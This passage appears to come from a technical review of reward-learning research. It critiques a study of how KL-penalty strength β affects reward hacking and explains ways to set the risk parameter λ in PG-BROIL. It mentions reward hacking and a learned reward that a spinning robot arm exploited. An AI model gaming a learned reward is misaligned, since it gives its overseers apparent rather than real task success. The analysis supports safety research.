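The evidence for this is weak. Three results can fall in six orders, so damage would rise steadily with β one time in six by chance, yet the paper reports p < 0.05. The recommended β comes from a curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to three points, so the fit is exact by construction, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. They call for tests with more values of β and other models.

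The measure of damage is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy had grown more than the learned reward relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, possibly because of a division by nearly zero. If the first accuracy measurement was zero, the formula would divide later accuracies by about 0.0000001, and an accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. The damage score ignores negative gaps, so it would ignore this improvement.

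The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. The entropy of the models' answers, a measure of their variety, was almost the same for all three models (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative model gained a little entropy in the second stage. The paper states that a higher β lowers entropy, but the proof in its appendix leads to the opposite result. β also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cautious start from that of the later penalty.

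Even if the result holds up, it applies only to caution about leaving the starting model. The second stage maximised the average of the three reward models without penalising their disagreement, so it did not test pessimistic optimisation, which is caution about the reward. The result is still a reason to measure hacking again whenever a cautiously trained model is trained further.

### Setting λ without true scores

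Javed and colleagues picked λ in TrashBot and Boxing by looking at the true results, which someone using PG-BROIL in practice can't do. The best λ also depends on the risk measure, and in TrashBot it was 0.8 with CVaR and 0.7 with the smooth alternative.

One way to choose λ is to start from how bad failure would be. Under the BROIL objective, giving up 1 unit of mean return is worthwhile only if CVaR, which measures the tail, rises by at least λ/(1 − λ). That is 4 units when λ = 0.8 and 0.25 when λ = 0.2. Someone who can say how much average performance they would give up for a given improvement in the worst cases can calculate λ from the answer. But both quantities are in units of the learned reward, which may not correspond to anything people can judge.

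Comparing policies with a trusted one makes λ easier to choose. One can train policies with several values of λ and calculate how much each one's return differs from the trusted policy's under sampled rewards held out of training. One can discard any policy that another beats on both mean and CVaR, which would have removed λ = 0 in Pointmass. One then picks the policy with the highest mean among those whose average over the worst 5% of differences stays above an agreed limit. This limit applies only to what the new policy does differently, so the trusted policy has to be good enough to set a useful standard.

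New rankings can also help choose between the candidates. Held-out pairs from the original demonstrations are a poor test, since the learned reward for the spinning robot arm passed such a test easily. A better test is to show a person runs of equal length from the policies trained with different values of λ and ask which is best. With three candidates, that takes only three comparisons.

Removing the uncertainty is often better than choosing a λ for it. In Pointmass, crossing the grey ground earns 5 per step on average and avoiding it earns 0. If someone could tell the robot in advance whether the ground carries a penalty of 500, it could cross in all other cases and average 30. Full knowledge of the reward would raise this only to 32, so one well-chosen question gives most of the benefit.

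Adding two rankings had a similar effect in Breakout, where the cautious rule would then have picked the policy that scores 401. Before the correction in Seaquest, changing λ would probably not have helped, because the idle agent came first on both the mean and the bound.
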